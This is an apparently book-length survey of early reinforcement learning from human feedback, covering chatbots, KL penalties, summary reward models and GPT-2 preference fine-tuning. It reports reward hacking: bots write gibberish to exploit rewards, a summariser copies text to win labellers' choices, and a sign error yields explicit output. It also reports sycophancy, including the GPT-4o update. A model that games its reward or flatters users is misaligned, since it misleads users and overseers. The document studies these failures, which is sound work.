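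The reward model and the policy learned at the same time, a year before Christiano and colleagues did the same for simulated robots and games. Over three training runs of 850 calls each, the system asked for a rating 454 times, or after 18% of calls. From the 500th call on, callers rated 90.9% of its calls a success. A system that asked after every call and treated each answer as correct reached 87.1%, which was significantly lower. Having fewer ratings did not hurt performance, probably because the reward model smoothed out careless answers.

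The reward model also made errors, nearly all of them failed calls that it classified as successes. Among the calls after which it did not request feedback, callers considered 204 to be failures, and the model identified only 52% of these. It identified practically all the successes. As the policy improved, failures became rare, so the model had few examples of them to learn from and tended to classify calls as successful.

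### Right, wrong and why

A caller who says "no" to Su and colleagues' question doesn't explain what went wrong. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a bot could learn from explanations in ordinary language. The bot answered questions about films by choosing from a list of possible answers. Asked who wrote the story of *Coraline*, it answered "fantasy". A crowd worker replied that fantasy was a genre, and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman.

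Researchers compared two main ways for a chatbot to learn from conversations with a teacher. Reward-based imitation trains the bot to repeat the answers marked as right and ignores the others. Forward prediction trains it to predict what the teacher will say next, given the question and the bot's answer, and needs no scores. For example, to predict that the teacher will mention Neil Gaiman after a question about *Coraline*, the network has to connect the book with Gaiman, and it can then use this connection to answer the question.

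The bot started with 1,000 questions and their correct answers, then received written feedback on its answers to 10,000 more.

| Training on the 10,000 new questions | Accuracy, no answers marked right | Accuracy, all right answers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.1% |

For comparison, a bot trained on 5,000 questions with correct answers reached 42.9%, and one trained on 10,000 reached 47.6%. Written feedback was almost as useful as a large set of correct answers, but the crowd workers could see the correct answers, and many of their comments included one. In a test with artificial feedback, forward prediction reached 36.1% when the teacher supplied the right answer after a mistake, but only 18.8% when the teacher just said whether the answer was right. Ordinary users who ask about a film usually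 don't know the answer, so their comments would be less informative.

Forward prediction was also unstable. In a simpler simulated task, Li and colleagues alternated between training the bot and using it to collect new feedback. Its accuracy over six rounds was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the bot answered nearly everything correctly, nearly all the feedback was praise, and the network learned to predict the same response whatever the question. The bot's answers then got worse, which produced criticism to learn from, and the cycle repeated. Giving equal weight to different kinds of feedback kept accuracy at about 97%, and so did having the bot answer at random half the time.

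### MILABOT: choosing among 22 repliers

In 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities to build a bot that could chat about popular topics through its Alexa voice assistant. The competition gave researchers a large number of real users who were not following a script, which was rare. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the entry from Montreal. MILABOT ran 22 programs, some neural networks and others collections of templates, and chose one of their replies. To a user with two rabbits, for example, it could say "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", ask the user to elaborate, or say "bye doggie".

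A neural network scored each candidate reply using 1,458 features of the reply and the conversation. Like SPoT's ranker, it could choose only from what the other programs produced. The researchers trained it on 199,678 ratings from crowd workers, who read part of a conversation and rated four possible replies from 1 to 5. On new examples, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' ratings. It picked excellent replies more than twice as often as simple rules did, but about 46% of its choices were still poor or very poor.

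The crowd workers often gave high ratings to vague replies that would suit any topic. One such reply does little harm, but a conversation full of them is tedious, and the workers judged only one turn at a time. Serban and colleagues corrected for this by hand. For example, four programs mostly produced such replies, so the researchers lowered every 5 those programs received to a 4.

They also tried to learn from users, who could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. A reward model trained on part of a set of 4,340 rated conversations predicted new ratings poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.19. Its average squared error was 0.96, barely better than the 0.99 from always predicting the average rating. A single misunderstanding at the end could lower the rating of an otherwise good conversation, and ratings also depended on speech recognition errors, the user's mood and whether the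 user had hoped to play a game.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) reports three tests that randomly assigned Alexa users to versions of the chatbot that chose replies in different ways. The table gives users' average ratings.

| How MILABOT chose replies | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: use one program, or another if the first has no reply | 2.86 | – | – |
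| Scorer trained on crowd ratings | 2.80 | – | – |
| The same scorer, adjusted to predicted user ratings | 2.74 | – | – |
| REINFORCE on predicted user ratings | 2.84 | – | – |
| REINFORCE on actual user ratings | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Q-learning in simulated conversations | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

To train the system with REINFORCE on actual ratings, the researchers divided each conversation's rating equally among its turns, but gave a reply no reward if the user's next message was negative. This was an early use of people's reactions as implicit feedback. For Q-learning, they built a simulator that drew real conversations from the logs and predicted what type of message the user would send next. It used the crowd-trained scorer as the reward. The simulator let the system learn to take later turns into account, which the crowd workers had not judged.

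Q-learning did significantly better than the other methods in the first test, where each method received about 200 ratings. REINFORCE did better than Q-learning in the second test, with about 600 ratings each, and the two practically tied in the third, so the results don't establish which is better. In the only test that included all six methods, the system did no better than a fixed rule when it used nearly 200,000 crowd ratings directly. The researchers did not repeat the fixed rule in the later tests, so a change in the users between tests could explain why REINFORCE scored higher there.

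### A bot that asked what it should have said

MILABOT's ratings came at the end of a conversation, too late to ask about a particular reply. Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot that checked for dissatisfaction after every turn. They collected ratings from crowd workers who chatted with an early version, then used 1,000 of the ratings to train a classifier that predicted from the latest messages whether a partner was satisfied. A message such as "What are you talking about?" is a clear sign that the previous reply made no sense.

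If the classifier judged the partner satisfied, the bot carried on and saved the partner's message as a new example to imitate. If not, it apologised and asked what it should have said instead. About half of the answers were replies the bot could have used word for word. Others were suggestions such as "you could say hey, i'm 30", or instructions to answer the question. The researchers left the answers unedited and trained the network that chose the bot's replies to predict them as well. This method, forward prediction, let the bot learn from instructions without repeating them.

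The bot chose its replies from a stored list. Hancock and colleagues tested it by mixing the reply a person had given with 19 random ones and measuring how often the bot picked the person's reply.

| Training data | Accuracy with 20,000 human examples | Accuracy with 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between people only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied partners | 35.4% | 45.0% |
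| Plus 60,000 answers to the bot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

On average, 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied partners, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the bot had just made. Feedback on the current version of the bot was slightly more useful than feedback on an older one. But the gains shrank when the bot already had plenty of ordinary training data. The test also counts a different reply as wrong even if it is good, so it measures the quality of conversation only indirectly.

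Training the bot to imitate its own replies made it much worse. With 20,000 human examples, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when the bot imitated only replies that seemed to satisfy the partner. eBay's logged translations had helped because they came from a better system, whereas this bot was copying its own mistakes.

The classifier was also much better at finding mistakes than the bot's own uncertainty. When the bot instead asked for feedback whenever it was unsure which reply to choose, only about 39% of the flagged replies were mistakes, compared with 84% for the classifier. A bot may be unsure because several replies would be equally good, and it may be confident about a bad one. Uncertainty had worked better for Su and colleagues because it concerned whether a finished call had succeeded, not what to say next.

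### Rewards read from the conversation

Even an occasional question interrupts a conversation. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used signals that people give without being asked. They put more than 40 chatbots online, all of them small recurrent or similar networks trained on film dialogue or posts from the website Reddit, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. From these logs they computed several rewards:

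- how positive the user's messages were, and whether they became more positive
- how long the conversation lasted and how many words the user typed
- how often the user typed "ha"
- how similar the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message
- whether the bot asked a question.

They trained new bots on the log alone, which let them try different rewards on the same conversations and test each bot before releasing it. They cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, as a warning against letting a bot learn from the public unchecked. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and pro-Hitler messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

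The public record doesn't establish whether Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racism from its users, though people often describe it that way. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it. After Tay posted racist messages, the company blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, which it didn't explain. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Others appeared in Tay's own replies, and it is unclear whether these came from its original training data, stored messages or changes to its parameters. There is also no public evidence that Tay used ratings or reinforcement learning. Tay's case shows that some users will deliberately try to make a bot misbehave, so a company that trains on their messages needs to check both the data and the resulting bot.

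Learning from a fixed log also makes it hard to correct overestimates. Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which values each word partly by the best word that could follow it. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a small log, most of the estimates are little more than guesses. If all 20,000 words are really worth 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.4, and the algorithm will use it as if it were accurate. A bot that kept talking to people could correct the estimate by trying the word, but one that learns only from the log can't.

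### The KL penalty

To keep the bot from following such errors, Jaques and colleagues penalised it for moving away from the model it started from. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had already used this method to make computer-generated melodies follow rules of music theory. The rules covered only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and the starting model had learned much of the rest from real music. Earlier methods such as MIXER used imitation only as a starting point, so reinforcement learning could overwrite what the network had learned. *Sequence Tutor* kept an unchanged copy of the starting model and compared the new policy with it throughout training.

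If p is the starting model, q the new policy and r the reward, training maximises

E[r] / c − D(q ‖ p), where D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) [log q(y) − log p(y)].

E[r] is the average reward of the policy's outputs. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the new policy gives every output y the same probability as the starting model, and grows as the two move apart. The larger the constant c, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less influence the reward has.

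Like the gradient in REINFORCE, the penalty splits into one term per word. Each word then earns

r / c + log p(word) − log q(word).

The term log p(word) penalizes unnatural words. The penalty is 0.7 for a word to which the starting model gives a probability of one half, and 9.2 for a word with a probability of one in 10,000. The last term, −log q(word), rewards the policy for spreading probability over several words, so it is less likely to give everyone the same reply.

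The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/c) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a bot has three possible replies. A plain one has a reward of 0.2, a cheerful one 0.6, and a garbled string of questions 1.0, because the reward counts questions whether or not they make sense. The table shows how often the best policy would choose each reply.

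| Policy | Plain | Cheerful | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 20% | 0.01% |
| c = 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% |
| c = 0.2 | 35% | 65% | 0.2% |
| c = 0.05 | 0.05% | 40% | 60% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a moderate penalty, the policy shifts towards the cheerful reply, which earns a higher reward and is still natural. If the penalty is too weak, the policy shifts towards the garbled reply, even though the starting model would almost never produce it. Developers therefore have to find a suitable value of c by trial and error.

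The real bots behaved much like the toy example. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn, always used the maximum of 30 words or punctuation marks, and wrote phrases such as "how do you work for you". With the penalty, the bot wrote recognisable English and became more polite and cheerful. Ninety crowd workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Training method | Quality | Fluency | Empathy |
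|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.58 |
| Sample words from the starting model and pick the one with the highest Q | 1.64 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Q-learning with the KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.56 |
| KL penalty and a softer maximum | 2.33 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| The same, with several starting models averaged | 2.60 | 3.47 | 2.89 |

The softer maximum reduces the overestimation by taking all possible next words into account, not just the one with the highest estimate. As a group, the bots with the penalty had significantly higher total ratings than those without it, but even the best one scored only 2.60 out of 7 for quality. The penalty prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning would otherwise have done. However, Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that their training did not improve quality ratings over the starting model, although users did respond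 more positively.

### Pleasing people and helping them

Jaques and colleagues trained a separate bot on each signal. The bot rewarded for positive messages from users had the highest quality rating, 2.47, while the one trained on users' explicit upvotes and downvotes scored 2.14. The researchers conclude that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn, since few users voted. The evidence for this is weak, because the margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5, and four of the seven other signals, including laughter and the number of words users typed, produced lower quality ratings than votes did.

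All the bots trained on these implicit rewards became more cheerful and supportive. This may be welcome in small talk, but a user who describes a bad plan will probably also respond more positively to encouragement than to criticism. The KL penalty does little to prevent flattery, because flattery sounds natural. In the toy example, a moderate penalty almost eliminated the garbled reply, but the cheerful one still rose from 20% to 65%.

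OpenAI encountered this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

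The usual tests missed the problem. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like a model will not detect that the model has learned to please them at the expense of good advice. MILABOT's researchers had relied on the same kind of test, but their bot was too limited for this to matter much.

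Recent studies have returned to the idea behind the self-feeding chatbot, using logs of conversations with large language models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, published in 2025, Liu, Zhang and Choi looked for messages in which users reacted to an earlier answer, for example by asking for clarification. Training on the content of these reactions improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Jin, Xu and colleagues reported more positive results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, published the same year. They used people's follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, then trained a model to prefer the rewritten versions. The model became better at following instructions and adapting to individual users. As in Hancock and colleagues' experiment, the messages were useful because, unlike a thumbs-down, they described a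 better answer.

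## 2018 and 2019: Reward models for summaries and for GPT-2

Two people who ask for a summary of the same news articles may want different things from it. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example of Lee Harvey Oswald shooting President Kennedy. This fact belongs in a summary about the assassination but matters less in one about Kennedy's childhood, and a newcomer needs it more than someone who has studied the case for years. ROUGE can't account for these differences because it compares every summary with the same references. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and at OpenAI instead trained reward models on people's judgements of text, then used reinforcement learning to produce text that these models scored highly.

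### Ten comparisons from one reader

*APRIL* (2018) describes the Darmstadt researchers' first system, which learns what one reader wants to know about one topic. It builds a summary of up to 100 words from sentences in about ten news articles. Akrour and colleagues had used the name APRIL for a different method in 2012.

The comparison method that Sokolov and colleagues had tested on translations would have needed far too many answers for this. It took more than 100,000 in their experiment, partly because it discards each answer after one update. The new system keeps all the answers and works in two stages.

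1. It shows the reader pairs of summaries and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the reader's choices. The model describes each summary by 200 numbers, which depend on the pairs of neighbouring words it contains.
2. It uses the model to rank thousands of candidate summaries, and treats a summary's position in this ranking as its reward. A policy then practises building summaries one sentence at a time, and receives the reward when a summary is complete.

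Only the first stage needs the reader, who may answer as few as ten questions.

Ten answers are very little evidence for setting 200 weights, so the system mixes the learned score with a hand-written one that favours summaries that cover much of the articles and don't repeat themselves. In the 2018 version, the learned score counted for 30% after ten answers and 70% after 100. When the researchers left out the hand-written score, the score learned from ten answers never produced a better ranking than the hand-written score alone.

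Gao and colleagues tested the system on simulated readers who judged summaries by ROUGE. For a reader who never made a mistake, the rank correlation between the system's scores and the reader's rose from 0.30 to 0.37 after ten answers and to 0.59 after 100. For a reader who often misjudged summaries of similar quality, it rose only to 0.31 after ten answers and 0.33 after 100. Even so, the system generally did at least as well on ROUGE with ten answers as the older method did with 100.

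The researchers asked 12 people to compare summaries and, separately, to mark every important word pair in a summary. On average, a comparison took 43 seconds and marking a summary took 102 seconds. The participants rated comparisons 3.8 out of 5 for ease of use and marking 2.4.

The same study measured how often people chose the better summary. Gao and colleagues gave every summary a quality score from 0 to 10, based on ROUGE, and found that people chose the higher-scoring one more often when the gap was wide. This formula fitted the results well:

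P(reader picks the better summary) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / 2.14)).

The estimated chance that a person picks the summary with the higher ROUGE score is 61% when the gap is one point and 91% when it is five. In one pair with a gap of about one point, 7 of the 12 people picked the higher-scoring summary, and in another with a gap of about five, all 12 did. These figures support Akrour and colleagues' warning that people make more mistakes when the options are about equally good. But some of these choices may not be mistakes, since the lower-scoring summary could be the better one.

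The 2019 version of the system therefore uses questions about summaries that are as different as possible. Each question pairs a new summary with one from the previous question, so a reader who answers ten questions reads 11 summaries instead of 20.

Seven people each answered ten questions about three topics. For each topic, they then chose between the summary adapted to their answers and one based on the hand-written score alone. They picked the adapted summary in 15 of 21 choices, with six, five and four of the seven people preferring it on the three topics. If they had chosen at random, the chance of picking it at least 15 times would have been about 4%, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The summaries were still rough, and one about the removal of the Berlin border crossing Checkpoint Charlie ended with the fragment "U.S. Army Sgt."

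A personal reward model of this type avoids the averaging that hid individual raters' tastes in the restaurant experiment, but a reader has to answer ten new questions for each new topic.

### A reward model for news summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, wanted a reward that would work for any news article without asking the reader questions. They used ratings other researchers had collected for summaries of 500 articles. Each article had five summaries, one written by a person and four by computer systems, including two of Paulus and colleagues' networks. Five crowd workers had rated each of the 2,500 summaries from −1 to 1, and Böhm, Gao and colleagues treated the average as the summary's true quality.

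They first checked how well ROUGE agreed with these ratings. Like BLEU, ROUGE is more reliable for whole systems than for single texts, but using it as a reward in reinforcement learning requires it to be reliable for comparing summaries of the same article. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two of the five. Only four in ten of the summaries that would be classed as good using ROUGE were also good according to the human ratings.

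Their own reward model takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. The pretrained network BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small network converts these into a score. The researchers left BERT unchanged, partly because 2,500 summaries were too few to retrain it. They trained the small network in two ways: to reproduce the average ratings, or to put pairs of summaries in the right order with the Bradley-Terry loss.

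| Score | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Summaries picked as good that people also rated good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 39% |
| Best reward model without BERT | 0.40 | 50% |
| Reward model with BERT, trained on ratings | 0.49 | 54% |
| Reward model with BERT, trained on pairs | 0.51 | 56% |

BERT contributed about half of the improvement over ROUGE-1, since its pretraining left the small network with less to learn. Training on pairs worked slightly better than training on ratings, the reverse of the Heidelberg result for translation. The pairs came from the same ratings, so the difference can't be due to how reliably people rate or compare summaries. The test summaries came from the same sources as the training summaries, so it's unclear how well the model would score a new system's output.

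Böhm and colleagues then used the best reward model to train two summarisers. The simpler one selected sentences from the article, and received a small extra reward for each of the first three it chose. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles, giving them an average of 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 3. Two earlier systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66, and the one rated 1.66 had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. The systems differed in more than their rewards, so the rewards may not fully explain the ratings.

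The other summariser allows a cleaner comparison. One part of it selects sentences and another rewrites them. The researchers trained the selecting part with either ROUGE or the learned reward, and three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating (1 to 3) | Rated higher | Summaries with repeated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% | 6 of 20 |
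| Learned from people's ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% | 2 of 20 |

As in Paulus and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the summaries with the lower ROUGE score. Reinforcement learning left the rewriting part unchanged, so the learned reward couldn't correct that part's errors. For example, one article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, had turned up late, but the summary said Mayweather made the promise.

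Böhm and colleagues point out that other systems needed 287,000 articles with reference summaries, about a hundred times the number of rated summaries they themselves used. This comparison overstates the saving in data for the rewriting summariser, because its rewriting part had also been trained on reference summaries.

In all these Darmstadt experiments, reinforcement learning trained the policy only to choose among sentences that journalists had written, so the policy couldn't exploit a bad reward model by writing gibberish, as a policy that generates its own text can.

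### Four outputs and two copies of GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method that Christiano and colleagues had used for robots and games to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Two of their four tasks were to continue a passage of fiction, one in a positive mood and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after the text and let the model continue. Reddit users write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before their own summaries.

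Training has three steps.

1. The language model writes four outputs for the same input, and a labeller picks the best. The labellers worked through the company Scale AI. Offering four outputs instead of two makes better use of the time a labeller spends reading the input.
2. The reward model learns to predict these choices. It is a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produces a single number.
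3. The policy, another copy of GPT-2, writes two million outputs, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

If the four outputs have predicted rewards r₁ to r₄ and the labeller picks output k, the loss for the reward model is

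−log [exp(r_k) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))].

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. If the predicted rewards for four outputs are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the predicted probabilities that the labeller picks each one are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The loss is 0.49 if the labeller picks the first output and 2.49 if the labeller picks the third.

In an earlier version, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and many ratings fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training as labellers got used to better outputs, much as the people who trained virtual dogs had changed their standards.

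The reward model and the policy both benefit from GPT-2's pretraining on language. The researchers tried to combine them in one network, so that training the policy would also improve the reward model. This failed because the policy trained on two million outputs and the reward model on at most 60,000 human choices. To maintain performance on both tasks, the network would have had to train on the same choices so many times that it would have overfitted them.

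### The best policy under a KL penalty

The policy's reward includes the KL penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies and chatbots. If p is again the original model, q the policy, r the predicted reward and b the strength of the penalty, an output y earns

R(y) = r(y) − b log [q(y) / p(y)].

The best policy has the same form as in the example of the plain, cheerful and garbled replies:

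q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/b) over all possible outputs. To see why this is the best policy, replace r(y) in the first formula with b log [q*(y) Z / p(y)], which is the second formula solved for r(y). The p(y) terms cancel, and the average of R becomes

b log Z − b D(q ‖ q*).

The term b log Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so no other policy can do better than q*.

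Suppose the original model gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With b = 1, the formula multiplies 0.9 by exp(0) and 0.1 by exp(2), which gives 0.9 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. With b = 0.5, the second factor is exp(4), and the probabilities become 0.14 and 0.86. The table compares these two policies with the original one and with one that always produces the second output.

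| Probabilities of the two outputs | Average reward | KL divergence | Average R, b = 1 | Average R, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (original) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | **0.49** | 0.70 |
| 0.14 and 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.13 | **0.93** |
| 0 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

With b = 1, always producing the better output is worse than not training, because the penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

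Nobody can compute Z exactly for real text, because it is a sum over every possible output. Ziegler and colleagues instead estimated how well the best policy would do by sampling many outputs from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/b). Their own policies fell clearly short of that estimate after training on two million outputs, though longer training closed most of the gap. Such an estimate needs too many samples when the best policy is far from the original model, because the original hardly ever produces the outputs that the best policy favors. Later direct preference methods, such as the one in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), use the same formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

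Runs with the same b could end up at very different distances from the original model, so in the fiction tasks the researchers set a target for the KL divergence instead. The program raised b by up to 2% at each update when the divergence was above the target and lowered b when it was below. The target was 10 for positive mood and 6 for description. At a divergence of 10, the tuned model typically gives its own outputs about 22,000 times the probability they had under the original, compared with about 400 times at a divergence of 6.

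The researchers also ran a test without the KL penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward. Given a passage about a woman who would always love someone, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier assigned such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety also produced gibberish.

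### 5,000 choices for style

For the two fiction tasks, 5,000 choices were enough. Scale's labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's 88% of the time for positive mood and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement, and 2,500 were enough for positive mood. GPT-2 probably needed so few because it could already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text, and the reward model only had to learn which kind people wanted.

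Labellers also preferred this model 77% of the time to one trained on the review classifier. The classifier had learned what happy customers write, so it rewarded fiction that sounded like a positive review. For example, when one character in a Viking story rose to face another, the model trained on the classifier continued with "I love this. I love this whole room."

The model trained on people's choices produced text with recurring patterns. In one scene, friends of frightened villagers go to a police station for help, and a policeman smiles in all three of the tuned model's continuations that Ziegler and colleagues print. A smile is an easy way to satisfy someone choosing the happiest of four short texts, though it might seem odd to a reader of the whole story. The researchers call it perilous to have the same group of people train and evaluate a model, because a good result shows only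 that the model has learned to produce text they like.

### Summaries that copied

The summaries needed far more feedback. The main models used 60,000 choices each, and labellers judged new outputs throughout training. Feedback came in fastest at the start, and three-quarters of the choices made during training were in by the halfway point. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from GPT-2 and using all the choices collected up to then.

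For the final evaluation, three labellers judged the summaries of each of 1,024 texts. The table shows how often the majority preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation first, then the same 60,000-choice training | 80% | 74% |
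| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's outputs | 64% | 65% |

The last row measures the benefit of fresh feedback. For Reddit posts, the paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64%, but both figures favour fresh feedback. Fresh feedback made no difference in the fiction tasks, probably because they needed so little learning. All the summary results are noisy because each model comes from a single training run. On Reddit posts, for example, labellers preferred a model trained on 30,000 choices to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases.

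OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarisation model that learned to copy from its source. Its summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, so it was probably not an exceptionally good summariser. OpenAI reported how many sentences in the summaries appeared word for word in the source. The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source didn't support.

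| Training | Copied, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of references | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then people's choices | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| People's choices only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |

The copying was fairly selective. One Reddit post began by explaining that it had started as a YouTube comment. The model skipped this and copied four sentences almost exactly from the next paragraph, about the writer's love for a singer's music. It copied the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a word such as "okay". Ziegler and colleagues don't take this as proof that the reward model understood what was important, because the untuned model also skipped such openings.

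### Why the model copied

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, and didn't mention copying. The untuned model usually made things up when it used its own words, but it occasionally copied a sentence, and those summaries were accurate. Under those instructions, labellers would have been right to choose them. Training then made copying more common, which made the summaries truthful but dull.

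This doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to the human-written references, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers suspected that labellers were taking a shortcut by choosing whichever summary copied from the text, since spotting a copied sentence is much quicker than reading the whole text carefully to check whether a summary is true.

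Some references were certainly bad. The reference for the post about the singer was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a conscientious labeller might well prefer four copied sentences. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues later trained and supervised their labellers much more closely. These labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference, and the researchers generally agreed with them. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did poorly. The shortcut therefore seems a more likely explanation for the Reddit results than for the news results.

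Figures on agreement point the same way, though weakly. They show how often two people picked the same output out of four.

| Who judged | Positive mood | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix gives them as the agreement among labellers. Labellers agreed with the researchers somewhat more than with each other on positive mood, and less on Reddit summaries, though the margins of error are too wide for either difference to be reliable. One would expect the first pattern if everyone was attempting the same task and the researchers were more careful, and the second if many labellers shared a shortcut.

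Even the researchers often disagreed about which summary was better. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong, and honest people will weigh these faults differently. The researchers suggested asking labellers to describe a summary's problems or correct it, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one.

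Collecting fresh feedback during training made bad answers harder to catch. The system needed answers within about half an hour, so Scale had little time to check them, and some bad answers entered the training data before anyone identified the worker. Scale also mixed in test questions with known answers, but these used the original model's outputs, so workers could tell them from the real questions as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data had limited their results more than anything else, and they planned to collect choices in large batches between rounds of training.

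### Training towards the worst text

One night, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced nonsense, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed natural while its rating fell. In terms of the formula for the best policy, the model moved towards p(y) exp(−r(y)/b), which favours fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

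The instructions for the positive-mood task told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only such text, even when continuing innocent passages. The KL penalty did not prevent this, because it only keeps outputs close to what the original model might write, and GPT-2 had learned from all kinds of web pages. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop the process, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull.

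The OpenAI researchers had released their code for a smaller GPT-2, and *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an outsider's attempt to use it on tunes written in a text notation. To make passages end neatly, the code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any output without a full stop in the right place. The notation hardly uses full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from.

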